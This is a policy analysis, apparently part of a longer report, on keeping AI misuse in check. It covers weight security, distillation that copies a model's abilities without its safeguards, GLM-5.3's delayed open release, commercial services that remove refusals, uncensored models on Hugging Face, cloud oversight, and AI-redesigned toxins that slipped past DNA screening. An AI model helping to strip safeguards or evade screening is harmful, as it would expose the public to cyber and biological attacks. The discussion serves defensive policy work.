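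A well-guarded service can also push misuse towards a less guarded one. Anthropic says that one group trying to copy hacking skills from Fable 5 gave up and switched to an older Claude model and a rival company's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker.

### Stolen weights and copied abilities

All these controls depend on the weights staying with the developer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways an attacker could obtain them, including stealing passwords, bribing employees and compromising hardware suppliers. It also describes five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

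The size of the file helps the defender a little. A developer can cap the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold the weights, as Anthropic began to do in 2025. A thief could copy a 1.5-terabyte model in a little over three hours at one gigabit a second, but would need two weeks at 10 megabits a second, which gives staff a much better chance of noticing. The cap does not stop an employee from carrying the file out on a drive.

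The effects of a theft depend on what the thief does with the weights. A government that stole a leading model would probably keep it to itself, so its targets would face one better-equipped adversary. A thief who posted the weights online, as somebody did with LLaMA, would turn a closed model into an open-weight one before the developer could filter the training data or warn anyone.

An attacker can also copy a model's abilities without breaking in. In distillation, a standard training method, one model learns from another's answers, and an attacker can collect millions of these through ordinary accounts. According to Anthropic, the original model's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. It also found that the copy can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when few of the answers concern those subjects. Anthropic competes with the developers it accuses of distilling its models,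 so its account of their conduct calls for some caution. Anthropic's countermeasures include running classifiers that look for signs of distillation and showing users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

Once the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, it can no longer run classifiers on the model's use, ban users or withdraw the model, but it can choose when to publish. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners tried the model first, and other customers then got access through Z.AI's service. The weights reached Hugging Face on 28 August, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

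Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes the caution to the model's hacking ability, which grew faster than the company expected during post-training. By Z.AI's own figures, the model scored 84.5 on a test of finding software flaws, compared with 77.2 for its predecessor and 83.8 for Fable 5. On a test of exploiting them, it scored 54.4, more than double its predecessor's 24.4 but well behind the 78.0 of Claude Mythos 5. If these figures are right, less than 12 weeks after Anthropic launched Fable 5 behind classifiers, anyone could download a model that found flaws about as well.

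The delay was still unusual. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for holding back weights, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

The two weeks between the announcement and the release of the weights left very little time for repairs. Z.AI and Chinese security teams had used the model to find 2,436 flaws, the oldest dating from 1981, in 269 software projects, including parts of Linux. According to news.baeke.info (2026), Z.AI had disclosed 53 of them by the time of the announcement and was keeping the other 2,383 secret. Publishing the rest before the release would have meant about 170 a day. Maintainers may have repaired some of them privately, so the number disclosed may understate progress, but users would still have had to install the repairs.

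The strengthened refusals didn't last either. Sun Media's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) reported that on 31 August, three days after the weights appeared, a company launched a commercial service offering a version with the refusals removed. The company says it still blocks text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected that an American company was selling dangerous abilities without oversight. The US government's voluntary safety checks for new models didn't cover open ones, and no federal policy required developers to build in safeguards.

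The delay's only lasting benefit is what the security partners learned and fixed. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their strongest models for hacking. This requirement can last longer, for as long as the companies keep the weights to themselves.

Z.AI also had less to hold back because GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. All of GLM-5.3's gains came from post-training, so a skilled team could have tried to make similar gains itself, starting from the older weights.

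### Three release zones

Tse and colleagues' framework, which Z.AI co-wrote, uses GLM-5.3 as an example and sorts models into three zones before release. A developer may publish a green-zone model because the risk would be acceptable even after somebody removed its safeguards. A yellow-zone model gets a restricted or staged release, such as access through the developer's service or downloads for approved users only. The developer suspends the release of a red-zone model.

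The developer classifies a model by considering where people will run it, who might misuse it, what they could make it do after altering it, and how much harm society could absorb. Because of this last factor, an unchanged model could move from yellow to green if people repaired enough software or improved their checks on dangerous materials. Tse and colleagues also want developers to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, since nobody can restrict an open-weight model after its release.

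The yellow zone is the hardest part to apply. Vetting and staged access protect people only until the weights are public, so delaying publication is worthwhile only if something improves in the meantime. The framework requires an overall judgement but sets no minimum period, so a developer that wants to publish has wide discretion. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, its developer can no longer suspend its use and has to rely on other people's defences.

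The framework is also voluntary, but Chinese developers may face firmer rules. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought regulation might soon change.

### Hugging Face

A model-hosting site can see who uploaded a model, how the uploader describes it and how often people download it, but not what people do with it afterwards. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that somebody had removed their safeguards, according to the Transformer article *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The site removed one model that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks, but many others were still there in November.

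A count based on tags misses models whose uploaders don't label them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) instead mapped how open models descend from one another and which data sets they share, then used a small set of known examples to train a system to recognise uncensored models, which found more than 11,000. A hosting site could do the same and also test suspicious models with harmful prompts, so finding most uncensored models is probably easier than deciding what to do about them.

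Hugging Face has given itself broad powers to remove content and suspend accounts. Its rules require users to take steps before uploading anything that people could use to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terrorist material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The site judges models case by case, and ConductAtlas notes that the relevant clause sets out no criteria or process. The policy therefore allows Hugging Face to remove models stripped of their safeguards but does not require it to.

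Hugging Face's restraint is partly principled. In its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, the company argued that openness spreads power and lets many people help find and prevent harms, but admitted that openness reduces control over risk.

Nvidia's purchase of the site gives its owner a commercial reason to keep the catalogue large, because Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models. But Nvidia also needs the goodwill of governments that decide where it may sell those chips, which could make it more willing to remove the worst models.

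When one site removes a model, users often move it to another. Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, banned models of real people in 2025 after pressure from payment processors, but the processors couldn't recall the files. Civitai's users organised on the chat service Discord to save them, and more than 5,000 ended up on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

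Takedowns still raise *c*, the difficulty of finding and running a copy. A teenager who would search Hugging Face may not bother with an obscure forum and an unfamiliar file, but a criminal group will.

### Inference providers and cloud firms

An inference provider that hosts an open-weight model can restore much of the protection that doesn't come with the downloaded weights. It can read prompts, run classifiers, keep records and close accounts, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. Many providers have good reasons to do this, including their reputation and their other customers. A provider that advertises a model without refusals has the opposite incentive, and for now it can operate openly in the United States.

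A cloud firm that rents out whole machines can check a customer's identity and payment details, and can see how many accelerators the customer uses and for how long. But it normally doesn't read what customers run, and some machines encrypt data in use so that even the firm can't read it. One private copy of Kimi K3 running on 32 accelerators therefore looks to the firm much like a small company's ordinary work.

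| Who controls access | What they can see | What they can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a closed model | Accounts, prompts and answers | The model, for everyone |
| Model-hosting site | Uploaders, descriptions and download counts | Its own copy of the file |
| Inference provider | Accounts, prompts and answers | Its own service |
| Cloud firm | Customers, payments and machines in use | The rented machines |
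| Owner of a private machine | Everything | The owner's own copy |

American proposals on cloud computing mostly concern foreign customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud firms to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. At present a Chinese company that can't buy a restricted chip may be able to rent one in a Malaysian data centre. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the department apply export controls to foreigners who use such chips over the internet.

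Such rules could make it much harder for a foreign company to train a leading model on rented American chips. They would do little about stripped models, because an American customer could still spend $64 on an hour of computing. A rule covering every customer would reach further, but an identity check doesn't show what a customer intends to do, and most people who rent 32 accelerators under their own names have done nothing wrong.

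Even if American cloud firms checked every customer strictly, someone with a copy of the weights could take the file to a less strict foreign data centre in an afternoon. Governments could respond by restricting chip sales to countries with lax cloud firms, but this would also hurt those countries' honest customers. On a privately owned server, no outside company is involved, so the only remaining barriers are the price and speed of the hardware.

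### The case against central control

The more these companies can block, the more power they hold over everyone else. The June 2026 order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees and gave the company no specific details of the government's security concern. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known American use of export controls of this kind. A business in Nairobi that had built its work on Fable 5 lost access for nearly three weeks because of a decision in Washington. It would have kept access if it had used an open-weight model on its own computers.

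Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. Anthropic applies its 30-day retention rule even to business customers. It says it logs every time an employee looks at the data, deletes almost all of the data on time and doesn't train models on it. Even a hospital or law firm that believes this might be unable to send its records to another company.

These controls also hinder research, because the same knowledge can serve medicine and weapons. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, and its strongest models outperformed software built specially for proteins. Drug developers need this skill to design the harmless viruses that deliver gene therapies, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore planned to lift the biology safeguards only for a small number of approved researchers, and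 a good scientist at an unknown university may never be approved.

Tse and colleagues add that testers can more easily imitate attackers' methods on a model they fully control. Security teams can also adapt an open-weight model to their own networks and keep using it if a supplier cuts them off.

These are good reasons to oppose permanent control of every capable model, but much weaker reasons to oppose holding back a few of the most dangerous models for a limited time. Waiting an extra six months for one model's weights would inconvenience researchers, but they could study its predecessors in the meantime.

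### What a delay can buy

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that nobody can keep a dangerous ability scarce for long, because once one model has it, the cost of matching that model falls quickly. Toner calls the period before the ability becomes widespread an "adaptation buffer" and thinks governments should use it to prepare for wide access, since restrictions alone will fail.

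How much a buffer helps depends on how fast people prepare. If defenders repair half of the remaining flaws in a set of programs every *h* days, then after *t* days they will have repaired a share of 1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*) of the original flaws. The rates in the table are illustrative.

| Length of the delay | Half repaired every 30 days | Half repaired every 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 28% | 10% |
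| 3 months | 88% | 50% |
| 6 months | 98% | 75% |

At the faster rate, about 1,760 of Z.AI's 2,436 flaws would still be open after two weeks, and about 40 after six months. If defenders also need the first few weeks to organise, a short delay is therefore worth much less than its length relative to a long one might suggest.

Defenders had more than two weeks before GLM-5.3's weights appeared. Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview to selected security teams in April, so some of them had over four months with a model of similar or greater ability. This early access is the best argument for restricting a closed model even when an open one will soon match it. The lag of four to seven months measured by the UK AI Security Institute gives defenders a useful head start only if they have access to the closed model while attackers don't.

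The head start goes mainly to organisations that a developer already knows. Large software companies can use it well, but maintainers of small, widely used programs may hear about a flaw only when somebody else finds it. If a developer wants a delay to help these maintainers, it has to include them in its access programme or send them finished repairs.

A delay can also fail because no one is penalized for wasting it. The developer loses sales while it waits, but the benefit goes to hospitals, banks and water companies, which may not use the time to repair their systems. Governments could make the delay more useful than a voluntary pause alone by setting deadlines for repairing critical systems.

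### Protections outside AI systems

A repaired program resists an attack no matter which model helped plan it. The repair is as easy to copy as a model stripped of its safeguards, and an attacker can't undo it everywhere by altering one copy.

But users have to install the repair. A web browser usually updates itself within days, whereas a factory may run old software for years because stopping the machines is expensive. Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic describes criminals racing to exploit newly patched flaws before users update, and AI speeds up both sides. Automatic updates may therefore do more good than finding more flaws.

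DNA order screening works at a later stage of a possible attack. Someone who wants to build a virus from a model's instructions usually needs DNA, which is easier to buy than to make. Before filling an order, a careful supplier compares the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks who the customer is. These checks work the same way whether the customer used Fable 5, a model stripped of its safeguards or a textbook.

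AI can weaken this protection too. In October 2025 a team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed their DNA. The researchers worked only on computers. After they helped the software's makers update it, it caught about 97% of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. A 3% chance of success is unattractive to an attacker because a failed order can give the supplier their name, payment details and delivery address.

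Customers could still look for a supplier that doesn't screen, or buy a small machine to make DNA themselves. Tse and colleagues therefore mention mandatory screening as one way to make society more resilient. A mandate would be far easier to enforce than a ban on stripped models, because suppliers are relatively few and must ship a physical product.

Many harms have no equivalent checkpoint. Someone who makes sexual images of a child with an altered image generator needs no laboratory, supplier or flaw in anyone's software. Police can pursue the person and websites can remove the images, but usually only after the images have been made.
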